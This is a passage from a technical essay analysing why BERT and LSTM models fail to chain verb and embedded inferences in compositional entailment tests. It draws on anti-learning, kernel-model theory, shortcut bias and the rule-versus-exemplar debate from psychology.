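Results can also differ between training runs. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, researchers trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored close to 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but their scores varied greatly on a test designed to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups, one that made some use of sentence structure and one that failed catastrophically. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some models switch back and forth between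 competing rules within a single run while their accuracy on familiar data stays steady, so the score on unfamiliar data depends partly on when training stops.

Yanaka and colleagues' averages do not hide a split like this among the runs they did. With five runs, no single run can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so their reported figures imply that every run scored below about 32% in the failing cell, for both networks on both datasets. But with only five runs per condition, zero successes is compatible with a success rate of up to 43% by the Wilson formula, so a sizeable minority of further runs might have learned to chain.

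### How the choice of held-out data can push accuracy below chance

Some tests produce scores below chance even when there is nothing to learn. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) describe an example from the computer scientist Ron Kohavi. There are ten examples, five with label A and five with label B, and a program that always gives the most common label in its training data. The program is tested on each example after training on the other nine. When the test example is an A, the other nine include four As and five Bs, so the program answers B. The reverse happens when the test example is a B, so the program scores 0%.

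One example comes from brain scanning. Suppose a measurement is always 10 in the first trial of a session and 20 in the second, whether the person is doing task A or task B. The experimenter runs two sessions with A first and two with B first to balance the order, then tests a classifier on each session after training it on the other three. When the test session has A first, two of the three training sessions have B first, so A mostly goes with 20. The classifier learns that high values mean A and mislabels both test trials. The reverse happens when the test session has B first, so the accuracy is 0% even though the task doesn't affect the measurement.

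The effect can be large in less contrived cases. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested a standard classifier on random data, using a score for which chance is 0.5. When they left out one example at a time, the score averaged 0.23. When they also removed a training example with the opposite label, to keep the balance of labels constant, the average returned to about 0.5.

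These imbalances don't explain the results on the composite test. The basic inferences are split evenly between the two labels, so a network that learned only the label frequencies would not be biased toward entailment in the failing cell.

Kowalczyk describes another cause, closer to this case. In an artificial game, one player either beats all the others or loses to all of them, and the classifier has to tell wins from losses. With four players, a win for the first is (3, −1, −1, −1), a win for the second is (−1, 3, −1, −1), and a loss for the third is (1, 1, −3, 1). A standard similarity measure multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The two wins then have a similarity of −4, while the second player's win and the third player's loss have a similarity of +4. A classifier trained only on the first player's win and the third player's loss will therefore label the second player's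 win a loss.

Kowalczyk calls this anti-learning and proves that it affects a broad class of similarity-based classifiers whenever examples with opposite labels resemble each other more than examples with the same label do. Such classifiers can fit their training data perfectly and still get every case of an unseen kind wrong. In *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, Kowalczyk and Chapelle distinguish anti-learning from overfitting and treat it as a property of the dataset.

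Leaving particular combinations out of the training data can create the same situation. The simplest case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, point out that a model trained on three of the four input combinations will always get the fourth wrong. For example, if you leave out the case where both inputs are true, a true input always goes with a true output in the remaining three, so two true inputs look like even stronger evidence for "true".

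Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, varied how much data they held out of training. In their task, each example has two features and a context signal. The answer is the category of feature one in the first context and the category of feature two in the second. They held out combinations where feature one belongs to category 2 and feature two to category 1. When all of these are held out, two thirds of the remaining examples in the first context have the answer 1, and two thirds of those in the second have the answer 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right from the context alone, but this shortcut is wrong for every held-out example.

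Lippl and Stachenfeld first studied kernel models, which predict by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples. Each model scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out combinations. Three kinds of deep image network then scored below chance when all the combinations were missing from training, and above chance when only some were. The task and the types of network were the same in both cases, so the choice of training data pushed the scores below chance.

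The composite test has the same feature, because the failing cell consists of exactly the pairs where the correct answer differs from the verb's training label. The test is still fair, because a network that chained the two steps would pass it, as people do. But this feature means that 8.9% isn't a general measure of how badly BERT reasons.

Some researchers interpret scores below chance as no skill, which is reasonable for a small sample but doesn't fit networks that get nearly everything right in three cells and nearly everything wrong in the fourth. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* interprets its own results this way because such scores can arise in small samples with weak effects, and because forecasters couldn't have known in advance to reverse their predictions. Reversing the networks' predictions wouldn't help, since it would raise BERT's accuracy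 to 91% in the failing cell but lower its overall accuracy to 22.8%.

### The same scores from different mechanisms

BERT's scores rule out guessing, and they rule out chaining as its usual way of answering. They fit "verb only", but that describes only its answers, which more than one process could produce.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, demonstrated this with 270 small networks that classify strings of parentheses. The training strings either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, correctly nested, or had unequal numbers, so a network could classify them by counting alone or by also checking the nesting. The test strings, such as ")(", had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so a network that only counted would score 0% and one that checked the nesting would score 100%.

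Many networks did end up near one extreme or the other, but a third group judged each test string by its first symbol, a rule that neither extreme represents. These networks didn't use that rule on strings like those in training, where it would have caused many errors. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings. Networks that followed the nesting rule also differed internally. Many had components that tracked the nesting, but some types of these components worked against the correct answer.

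In BERT's case, a network that matches each premise to a similar training premise could score the same in each of the four cells as one that has learned which verbs are veridical.

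## How training produces the shortcut

On the basic inferences that Yanaka and colleagues used for training, chaining and answering by the verb always give the same label. A network can reach a very low loss with either strategy, so its training errors can't push it from one to the other.

### What the training data leave open

In every verb inference, the hypothesis is the clause that follows the verb in the premise, so a network can classify every such pair correctly from the verb alone. The embedded inferences require it to compare two sentences, but none of them contains an embedding verb. The network can therefore learn two separate procedures, answering by the verb when the premise begins "Someone VERB that" and comparing the sentences when it doesn't.

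Every sentence entails itself, so a verb inference is in effect a composite whose embedded step always succeeds. Seen this way, the verb inferences cover only two of the four cells:

| Verb | Does the hypothesis follow from the clause? | Present in training? | Correct label | The verb's label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veridical | yes | yes | entailment | entailment |
| veridical | no | no | non-entailment | entailment |
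| non-veridical | yes | yes | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| non-veridical | no | no | non-entailment | non-entailment |

A network that extends each verb's training label to the two missing rows gets the last row right and the second row wrong. Yanaka and colleagues found this pattern of scores.

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) call a test fair if the training data include every input that each combining function can receive, because otherwise the data don't determine what those functions are. In their simplest example, eight sentences of formal logic combine "if … then" with either "not" or a word that changes nothing. Training on four of the eight is enough, provided that they include all four pairs of truth values as inputs to "if … then" and both "true" and "false" as inputs to each of the other two words.

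The basic inferences don't meet this standard. The function to learn is AND, and no training pair combines a veridical verb with a failed embedded inference. You could reply that the embedded inferences fill the gap, since a plain statement such as "A cat was playing with a device" commits a speaker to the same things as "Someone knows that a cat was playing with a device", at least as far as the cat is concerned. But the network would have to discover this equivalence for itself, and no training label depends on it. (People pass the test without seeing such pairs, but they already know English. BERT's general training on text gave it some of the same knowledge, but not enough to prevent the failure.)

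Fair data may not be enough either. Standard networks, including several LSTMs, did poorly even on entailment datasets that met Geiger and colleagues' criterion for fairness. Only networks whose design followed the structure of the task did well, though not perfectly.

Geiger and colleagues' criterion also assumes that the learner sees the correct result of every intermediate step, whereas an entailment classifier sees only the final label. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show how much this can matter. They trained small transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. When each function was a random substitution of letters, networks that had seen only final outputs scored 0%, even with just two functions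 in a row. Networks that had also seen the intermediate outputs were nearly perfect. (This 0% isn't below chance, because a random string is almost never correct.)

The networks that saw only final outputs sometimes did well on new sequences of more varied functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced most of this success to test sequences that had the same overall effect as a training sequence. When they removed these overlaps, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also found that accuracy declines as the test puts functions in positions and pairings that were rare in training. Yanaka and colleagues' composites are an extreme case, because in training each verb appears only with its own clause as the hypothesis.

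The amount of data also favours learning the verb. In one pass through the SICK set, "remember" appears about 900 times, always with the label entailment, while each embedded pair appears once. BERT also makes more errors on the embedded inferences than on the verb inferences.

Neither imbalance can be the main cause. On the Boolean set, the verb inferences are far less dominant and BERT makes no validation errors on the embedded ones, yet its score in the failing cell is even lower than on SICK. Both sets, however, are missing the same rows.

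When the data allow several solutions, a network's design can affect which one it learns. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on an artificial reasoning task, BERT models learned a shortcut, while ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly, learned something more like a step-by-step loop.

### Kernel models

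It is hard to calculate which solution a large network will choose. The calculation is much easier for kernel models, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example:

f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training examples, and K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x and xᵢ are. Training assigns each example a weight aᵢ. The model multiplies each weight by the matching similarity and adds up the results. It predicts one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

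For example, suppose the inputs are coloured shapes, and the correct output is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.4 to an input with the same colour or the same shape, and 0 to an input that shares neither. The training set consists of a red circle and a blue circle.

Weights of +1.67 for the red circle and −1.67 for the blue one fit this data, because the red circle's total is then 1.67 − 0.4 × 1.67 = 1 and the blue circle's is −1. A blue square has a similarity of 0.4 to the blue circle and 0 to the red one, so its total is 0.4 × (−1.67) = −0.67. The model labels this unseen shape correctly, but with a weaker score. Lippl and Stachenfeld solve this case for any similarity *s* and find that the unseen shape's score is *s*/(1 − *s*) times the correct value.

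You can also describe a kernel model as a set of features with a weight on each. Many sets of weights may fit the same training data. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, settles on the set with the smallest sum of squared weights if all the weights start at zero.

This preference for small weights tends to spread weight across cues. If two equally strong cues always agree in training, the model could put a weight of 1 on one of them, for a sum of squares of 1. Putting ½ on each gives the same predictions in training, but the sum of squares is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The model therefore uses both cues, even if only one of them will be reliable later.

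### Why new combinations receive a sum

Lippl and Stachenfeld study inputs with several parts, such as a colour and a shape. They call a set of inputs "compositionally structured" if the similarity between any two depends only on how many parts they have in common. They prove that, for such inputs, a kernel model's output on a new combination can only be a sum of values, one for each of its parts or combinations of parts that also appeared in training.

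With two parts, the proof is short. Every training example contributes a baseline amount, which is the same for all new combinations. Examples that share the first part with the new input contribute an extra amount that depends only on that part, and examples that share the second part do the same for the second. No example shares both parts, since the combination is new. The output is therefore

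f(x) = f₁(first part) + f₂(second part)

with the baseline absorbed into either term. For an input from training there is a further term, f₁₂, for the exact combination of parts. This term allows the model to memorise any labels at all, but it contributes nothing when the combination is new.

Some tasks, including exclusive-or, are impossible for such a model however much it trains. With inputs of 0 and 1, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to f₁(0) + f₂(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(1), and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the first two scores are both negative, the other two can't both be positive, as exclusive-or requires. Deciding whether two items belong to the same group is impossible for the same reason.

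For AND, by contrast, the model can add up the inputs, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and output "true" when the total is above 1.5. Lippl and Stachenfeld list AND among the tasks that a sum can represent, so their theorem doesn't imply that a kernel model must fail on composites.

To apply the theorem to entailment, you can treat a pair as three parts: the verb, its clause and the hypothesis. For the composite about the cat and the muddy boy, some basic inferences contain the verb and its clause, and others contain the clause and the hypothesis, but none contains all three. A kernel model could therefore add a value reflecting the verb's label to one reflecting the embedded inference's label. Its answer would then depend on the sizes of the two values and on the threshold for answering entailment.

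### How a sum of two cues can score zero

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the verb cue is +1 for a veridical verb and −1 for a non-veridical one, and the embedded cue is +1 if the embedded inference holds and −1 if it fails. Suppose also that each basic inference activates only one cue, so every training pair scores +1 or −1.

A composite activates both cues. If both carry over at full strength, the four cells score +2, 0, 0 and −2. Labeling them correctly requires a threshold between 0 and 2, which separates the top row from the other three. But any threshold between −1 and +1 fits the training data. A threshold of 0.5 labels all the composites correctly, while a threshold of −0.5 labels the two mixed cells positive, so the classifier computes OR instead of AND.

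The two training labels are equally common and their scores are symmetrical, so nothing moves the threshold away from the midpoint, 0. Now suppose that the verb cue carries over to composites at a strength of 0.9 and the embedded cue at only 0.4:

| Verb inference | Embedded inference | Score with equal cues | Score with unequal cues | Answer at threshold 0, unequal cues | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
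| entailment | entailment | +2 | 0.9 + 0.4 = +1.3 | entailment | 100 |
| entailment | non-entailment | 0 | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 | entailment | 0 |
| non-entailment | entailment | 0 | −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5 | non-entailment | 100 |
| non-entailment | non-entailment | −2 | −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3 | non-entailment | 100 |

The accuracies are the same as for the "verb only" strategy, even though the model uses both cues. At a threshold of 0, the stronger cue determines the prediction in every mixed case, however small its advantage. Strengths of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same four accuracies, and swapping the strengths would move the zero to the third row. An accuracy near zero therefore doesn't show that a network has ignored the embedded inference.

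The embedded cue would still affect the network's confidence. If each score were the difference between the two labels' softmax inputs, the probability of entailment would be 79% in the top row and 62% in the failing cell. Accuracy would not reflect this difference, since both probabilities are above 50%.

The verb cue probably carries over better than the embedded cue. A composite has exactly the same premise as one of the verb inferences, but the network has to recognise the premise of the embedded inference inside a longer sentence that begins "Someone VERB that". In training, that opening appears only in pairs where the verb determines the label. The strengths of the two cues would vary from pair to pair, so a network would get a pair in the failing cell right whenever the embedded cue was stronger. This might be why BERT scores 8.9% on SICK and not zero.

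The example assumes that a verb inference activates only the verb cue. If the network also counted the repeated clause as a successful embedded inference, verb inferences at full strength would score +2, or 0 for "hope" and similar verbs. The pairs scoring 0 are labeled non-entailment, so training would have to raise the threshold above 0. If the cues were equally strong, the network would then classify both mixed cells correctly. But every verb inference repeats the clause, so the network can fit those pairs without checking for the repetition.

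The example also suggests why a few composites in training can help so much. Suppose one of them combines "know" with a failed embedded inference. With unequal cues it scores +0.5, but its label is non-entailment, so the model can fit it by raising the threshold above 0.5. The same threshold applies to "remember" and "notice", so the change helps with those verbs too. BERT generalised in this way in Yanaka and colleagues' experiment, where training on composites from four verbs was enough for all fifteen.

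### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways in which kernel models go wrong even on tasks that a sum can represent.

The blue square scored −0.67 instead of −1 because the model attributed part of the blue circle's label to the exact combination of blue and circle, which a blue square doesn't share. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". They found the same effect in an addition task, where each part stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4 and the model has to output the sum. With the similarities from the example above, a model that trains only on pairs containing a zero multiplies every new sum by two thirds, so its answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7.

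More varied training pairs reduce the leak. Image networks trained to add pictured digits also gave sums that were too small, and the error shrank with larger training sets. This kind of leak weakens the scores but doesn't reverse them, so it can't lower accuracy below chance on its own.

A correctly labeled example can introduce a "shortcut bias". Adding a red square, with the correct output +1, to the two circles gives the model more information about squares, but weakens the score for the blue square from −0.67 to −0.47. Shape now predicts two of the three training labels, if squares are +1 and circles −1. The model therefore gives squares a value of about +0.165, which partly offsets the −0.635 it gives to blue.

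The answer is still right in this small example, but in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, where the context determines which feature matters, the bias was strong enough to reverse the answer. The hardest version holds out nine of the 36 feature combinations in each context. The context alone then predicts the correct label for 18 of the remaining 27 combinations, but the wrong label for all the held-out ones.

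A kernel model can solve the task by giving a value to each pairing of a context with a relevant feature. The models that failed put much more weight on the context alone, which gives the correct label for two thirds of the training data, and on exact combinations of all three parts, which let them memorise the rest. Whether a model failed depended on how strongly its similarity measure responded to pairs of parts compared with single parts, which varied with the depth of the network that supplied the measure. When Lippl and Stachenfeld held out only four combinations, the context predicted just 18 of 32 labels, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

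The image networks followed the same pattern. The researchers varied the distance between the digits for the networks that read handwritten digits. When the digits were closer together, these networks relied less on the context. Their accuracy on the hardest version rose from below chance to about 50%, which means they had lost the shortcut but had not learned the rule.

The verb in the entailment experiment is a more reliable cue than the context was in the context task. A third of the training examples in the context task contradict the shortcut, and the model has to memorise them. No verb inference contradicts the verb's label, and the embedded inferences can't contradict it because they have no embedding verb. The verb alone determines the label for about 97% of the SICK training pairs and two thirds of the Boolean ones. If a network has the bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, it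 should give the verb a larger share of the credit, as in the example with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4.

### How far the theory applies to BERT

The theorem applies to models whose representations stay fixed, so that training changes only how they use the similarities between inputs. Real networks usually change their representations too. Lippl and Stachenfeld found such changes in the networks that read digits, where their theory predicted the direction of the effects but not their exact sizes. They didn't test the theory on language models.

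Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, examined when training a language model on a new task resembles training a kernel model. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 16 or 64 examples per label. When they phrased the tasks as filling in a blank, 8 of 14 consistently showed kernel behaviour.

Kernel models matched ordinary training less well in conditions closer to Yanaka and colleagues' experiment. With a new classification layer on top of the network, as in Yanaka and colleagues' BERT, kernel models fell up to 16 points behind ordinary training on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points in a fill-in-the-blank format. Even in that format, training on the two large entailment collections, MultiNLI and Bowman and colleagues' SNLI, didn't consistently show kernel behaviour. On SNLI with 64 examples per label, the kernel model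 scored 65.5% and ordinary training 77.3%. Kernel theory is therefore at best a rough guide to Yanaka and colleagues' BERT.

More direct evidence comes from a different task. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, trained language models on a ranking with one exception. Team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 9, but team 6 beats team 4. The models then had to compare teams they hadn't seen together.

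In Cheng and Lippl's theory, a kernel model gives each team a rank and memorises the exception separately. The exception still distorts the ranks, pulling down the teams above the loop and pushing up those below it. Team 7 can then end up ahead of team 3, although it should lose to team 3. In the theory, a model trained without the exception never makes this kind of mistake, provided it represents the teams at least partly separately.

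They tested these predictions on four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, with one to four billion parameters. The models generalised well without the exception, but with it some scored below 50% on comparisons across the loop, while accuracy on comparisons on one side of it generally stayed above chance. When they retrained only the final layer, a stronger penalty on changing the weights eventually made the models wrong about teams 3 and 7 more often than not, again as the theory predicts. Kernel theory can therefore predict systematic errors in language models, but nobody has shown that it predicts the particular errors on composites.

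Learning new representations can also help a network. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks to judge whether two items belong to the same group, the task that a sum can't represent. Networks whose representations barely changed failed on new pairs, as the theorem requires, while those that learned new representations succeeded. But the networks that succeeded on this task still failed on the hardest context task, where they relied on the context as the kernel models had, so learning new representations doesn't by itself remove the shortcut bias.

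## A rule about the verb, or resemblance to examples?

A network can reach the "verb only" scores in at least two ways. It might have learned which verbs are veridical and predict entailment whenever one appears. Or it might retain the training pairs in some form and give each new pair the label of the training pairs most similar to it, as Yanaka and colleagues suggest.

If the network follows a rule about the verb, it labels the premise "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" as entailment because "remember" is veridical. If it relies on resemblance to examples, it gives the same answer because it has seen this exact premise in training with that label. With "hoped" in place of "remembered", both explanations predict non-entailment.

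Nearly every SICK composite has the same premise as a training pair, and that pair has the verb's label. Copying that pair's label therefore gives the same four accuracies as the verb rule (100, 0, 100 and 100%). The two strategies also make the same prediction for each pair, so a finer breakdown of the scores wouldn't distinguish them.

### Which parts have to match

The hypothesis that goes with this premise is "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud". Two training pairs overlap heavily with the composite:

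| Training pair | Label | Premise words shared (of 10) | Hypothesis words shared (of 8) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device → A cat was playing with a device | entailment | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A cat was playing with a device → The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud | non-entailment | 7 | 8 | 15 |

By this crude count, the composite is closer to the embedded inference, which has the correct label, so a learner that copied the label of the closest pair would get it right. But the LSTM labels every pair in the cell as entailment, including this one, and BERT does the same for about 91% of the cell. Resemblance can explain that answer only if each premise word counts more than twice as much as each hypothesis word.

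The relation between the two sentences also differs from that in the verb inferences labelled entailment. In every one of those, the hypothesis repeats the clause, but here it shares only the words "was" and "playing" with the clause.

Even within the premise, the words can't all count equally toward similarity. Suppose the verb inference with "remember" and this clause is in the validation set. The training set has the same clause under most of the other 29 verbs, and each of those pairs differs from the validation pair by one word. Their labels split almost evenly, since 14 of the 29 verbs are veridical and 15 are not. Copying the labels of the nearest pairs would therefore work about as well as guessing, but BERT gets 99.2% of the validation verb inferences right.

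If the networks rely on resemblance to examples, the resemblance that matters is mostly in the opening of the premise, especially the verb. Relying on that resemblance is already close to following a rule about the verb.

### Rules and exemplars in the study of categories

Psychologists have long disputed whether people sort things into categories by rules or by comparison with remembered examples, which they call exemplars. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed an influential version of the second view in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. In their theory, a new item acts as a cue that retrieves information about similar items from memory, and people classify the new item entirely from that information.

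Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, try to define the difference between applying a rule and judging by similarity. Suppose you meet something large, brown and furry that barks and has teeth. You might apply the rule "if something barks and is furry, then it is a dog". The rule's condition is either met or not, and it leaves out most of the animal's details. Or you might compare the animal with particular animals you remember. That match can be partial, and the remembered animals are described in as much detail as the new one.

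On this definition, "a premise with 'remember' means entailment" is a rule, because it requires an exact match on one word and ignores other words, such as "cat". On the exemplar reading, "cat" can also affect the prediction.

Hahn and Chater add that behaviour can fit a rule even when nothing is following that rule. Newton's laws describe the planets' orbits, but the planets contain no representation of those laws. Similarly, the accuracies in the "verb only" row describe BERT's answers but don't show that BERT has stored a rule about verbs.

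### Cue conflict, zero shot and partial exposure

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned the psychologists' distinction into a test for neural networks. Their illustration uses coloured shapes with made-up names. Green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps", whatever their shape. Three learners get different training examples, and each then has to name a green circle:

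| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner finds easier to use. People tend to use shape. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle, so it can only use colour.

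Partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. Feps now come in both shapes, so a learner looking for the simplest rule can discard shape. An exemplar-based learner compares the green circle with each example. The circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so the comparison is a tie. The purple diamond doesn't break the tie, because it has neither feature in common with the green circle.

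Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias as zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy. They first checked the measure on simple models that classify points on a plane. A linear classifier, which is rule-based by construction, showed no difference. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, showed a large difference. A small neural network fell in between.

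They then trained an LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half the reviews and is no more common in one kind than the other. With one sentiment held out in combination with "film", the LSTM had these accuracies on the missing combination:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7 |
| Zero shot | 84 |
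| Partial exposure | 30.1 |

An LSTM that had never seen "film" did well on reviews containing it. After it had also seen "film" in reviews of the opposite sentiment, it classified only 30.1% of the held-out reviews correctly. Exemplar bias alone doesn't explain this, because a learner that gave "film" and sentiment equal weight would score about 50%. The cue-conflict score shows that "film" was also easier for the LSTM to learn than sentiment, which explains why it scored below 50%.

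Image networks trained on photographs of faces behaved similarly. Dasgupta and colleagues tested six pairs of attributes, and accuracy after partial exposure was never significantly better than in the zero-shot condition. One small network, trained without any blond men, scored 60% at recognising them as men when its training data included all the other combinations, and 75% when the researchers also removed the blond women. The size of the network did not affect the gap.

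The extra examples also create a correlation of 0.58 between the irrelevant feature and the label, which alone might have caused the drop. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore built other training sets with the same correlation. The drop nearly vanished with these sets, but I don't think this settles the question.

The alternative sets include some examples of the combination that the main test holds out. In the face experiment, these examples make up a quarter of one class, and training on them could by itself improve accuracy.

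### Composites as a case of partial exposure

For veridical verbs alone, Yanaka and colleagues' experiment has the partial-exposure design. The relevant feature is whether the hypothesis follows from the clause, and the irrelevant one is whether the premise begins with a phrase such as "Someone remembered that". No training pair combines a veridical verb with a hypothesis that doesn't follow, so the failures occur on the combination missing from training.

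The zero-shot counterpart would train a network on the embedded inferences without any verb inferences. If the network then did well in the failing cell, but did badly once the verb inferences were added to the training set, it would show exemplar bias by Dasgupta and colleagues' measure.

The comparison wouldn't be exact, because the verb inferences also include verbs like "hope". "Someone hoped that a boy plays" doesn't entail "a boy plays", so a network has to use the verb to fit these pairs and can't just compare the clause with the hypothesis. A cleaner test would add only the verb inferences with veridical verbs.

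Even a clean result would be consistent with both a rule about the verb and resemblance to examples. Dasgupta and colleagues call a learner exemplar-based if it uses more features than it needs. A network might answer "entailment" if the premise begins "Someone remembered that" and compare the two sentences otherwise. It would fail the partial-exposure test and so count as exemplar-based, but it would be following a rule by Hahn and Chater's definition.

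Results from LSTMs and image networks may not carry over to BERT. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers, which are closer to BERT. When the transformers learned the examples through training, they generalised entirely by the simplest rule. They behaved like exemplar learners only when the examples were in the input with the question, which doesn't happen in Yanaka and colleagues' experiment. But the two features in Chan and colleagues' test were random vectors of equal prominence, whereas a verb is probably much easier to learn than the relation between two sentences.

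### A weight is also a sum of examples

For some models, the two readings describe the same calculation. Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of one example to the weights, so the final weights are w = Σ cᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the training examples and the cᵢ are the total amounts added. The score for a new input x is then

w · x = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ · x)

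The left side applies learned weights to the input. The right side is a kernel model that measures similarity with xᵢ · x.

For example, about 900 SICK training pairs contain "remember". If each adds 0.001 to the weight on that word, the weight reaches 0.9. You can describe that weight as one fact about "remember" with a strength of 0.9, or as 900 memorized pairs that each contribute 0.001 whenever the word appears.

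*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies this rewriting to the linear layers inside deep networks. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) extends the idea to whole networks, using a similarity measure that depends on the course of training.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty. Nosofsky and Johansen show that an exemplar model can reproduce many results that others had explained by rules, if its attention to different features can change. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, use a model of human categorisation with separate routes for rules and exemplars. They note that its rule route is equivalent to an exemplar model that attends only to the relevant features.

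The order in which a model learns things doesn't settle this question either. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) argues that language models may learn abstract classes before the peculiarities of individual words. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested one kind of evidence for this view by simulating learners that kept a separate record for each verb and shared no information between verbs. In 85% of runs, one such learner still appeared to distinguish verb classes before it distinguished the verbs within a class. Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that knowledge of classes and knowledge of individual verbs may not be separable in a network that stores both across many weights.

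The word "similarity" is therefore defensible, since training builds a network's answers from its examples. The word also allows for the clause to have some influence. But it suggests a comparison of whole pairs, and for the cat and the muddy boy that comparison favours the correct answer. Unless you specify which features count, almost any pattern of answers can be called similarity-based. For these networks, the accuracies support only similarity in the verb.

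### Separating the readings by experiment

Rule models and exemplar models make different predictions where the data are irregular. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language model GPT-J would turn invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". For adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", which are very regular, a rule model and an exemplar model matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives in "-ous", which are less regular, the best exemplar model agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule model 65.7%.

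Yanaka and colleagues' verbs are perfectly regular, except in the version of the experiment where they flipped the labels of 10% of the verb inferences. A network with a firm verb rule would ignore the flips and score as before. One that copied the label of the identical premise would change its answer on about 10% of the composites. The table compares that second prediction with the actual scores:

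| Verb inference | Embedded inference | BERT, if copying | BERT, actual | LSTM, if copying | LSTM, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | 90.0 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| entailment | non-entailment | 18.0 | 17.9 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| non-entailment | entailment | 90.0 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 89.9 |
| non-entailment | non-entailment | 90.0 | 95.6 | 87.6 | 98.3 |

BERT's scores all moved in the direction that copying predicts, and in the failing cell they moved by almost exactly the predicted amount. The LSTM's scores moved that far only where the hypothesis follows from the clause, which is where the composite most resembles the flipped pair overall.

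This evidence is suggestive at best, because BERT's original score in the failing cell varied a good deal between runs, and noisy labels could have made the networks less consistent in general. A better check would be to see which answers changed. If the networks copied remembered premises, the changes should be concentrated among composites whose own premise had a flipped label.

Another approach is to remove the training examples most similar to the test examples. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by training GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and leaving out a square block of 441 neighbouring sums. The model scored 100% when the test sums were chosen at random, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the omitted block, even though the training set still included more than 95% of all the sums.

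For composites, you would keep the verb fixed and vary how familiar the clause is. The SICK set can't be used for this as it stands, because every clause appears under all 30 verbs. Brumby and Hahn describe a human experiment with a suitable design. Participants learned an explicit rule about three features of a drawing and saw 12 examples. They then judged new drawings, half of which resembled the examples in features that the rule didn't mention. They made few errors, but they were faster to accept drawings that fitted the rule when the drawings also resembled the examples.

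In a version for composites, all the embedded inferences would stay in training, but each clause would appear in only some of the verb inferences. The test would use "remember" with embedded inferences that fail:

| Verb inferences in training that contain the clause | Verb rule predicts | Remembered pairs predict |
|---|---|---|
| with "remember" | entailment | entailment |
| only with other veridical verbs | entailment | entailment, perhaps less confidently |
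| none | entailment | weaker preference for entailment |
| only with verbs like "hope" | entailment | weakest preference, or non-entailment |

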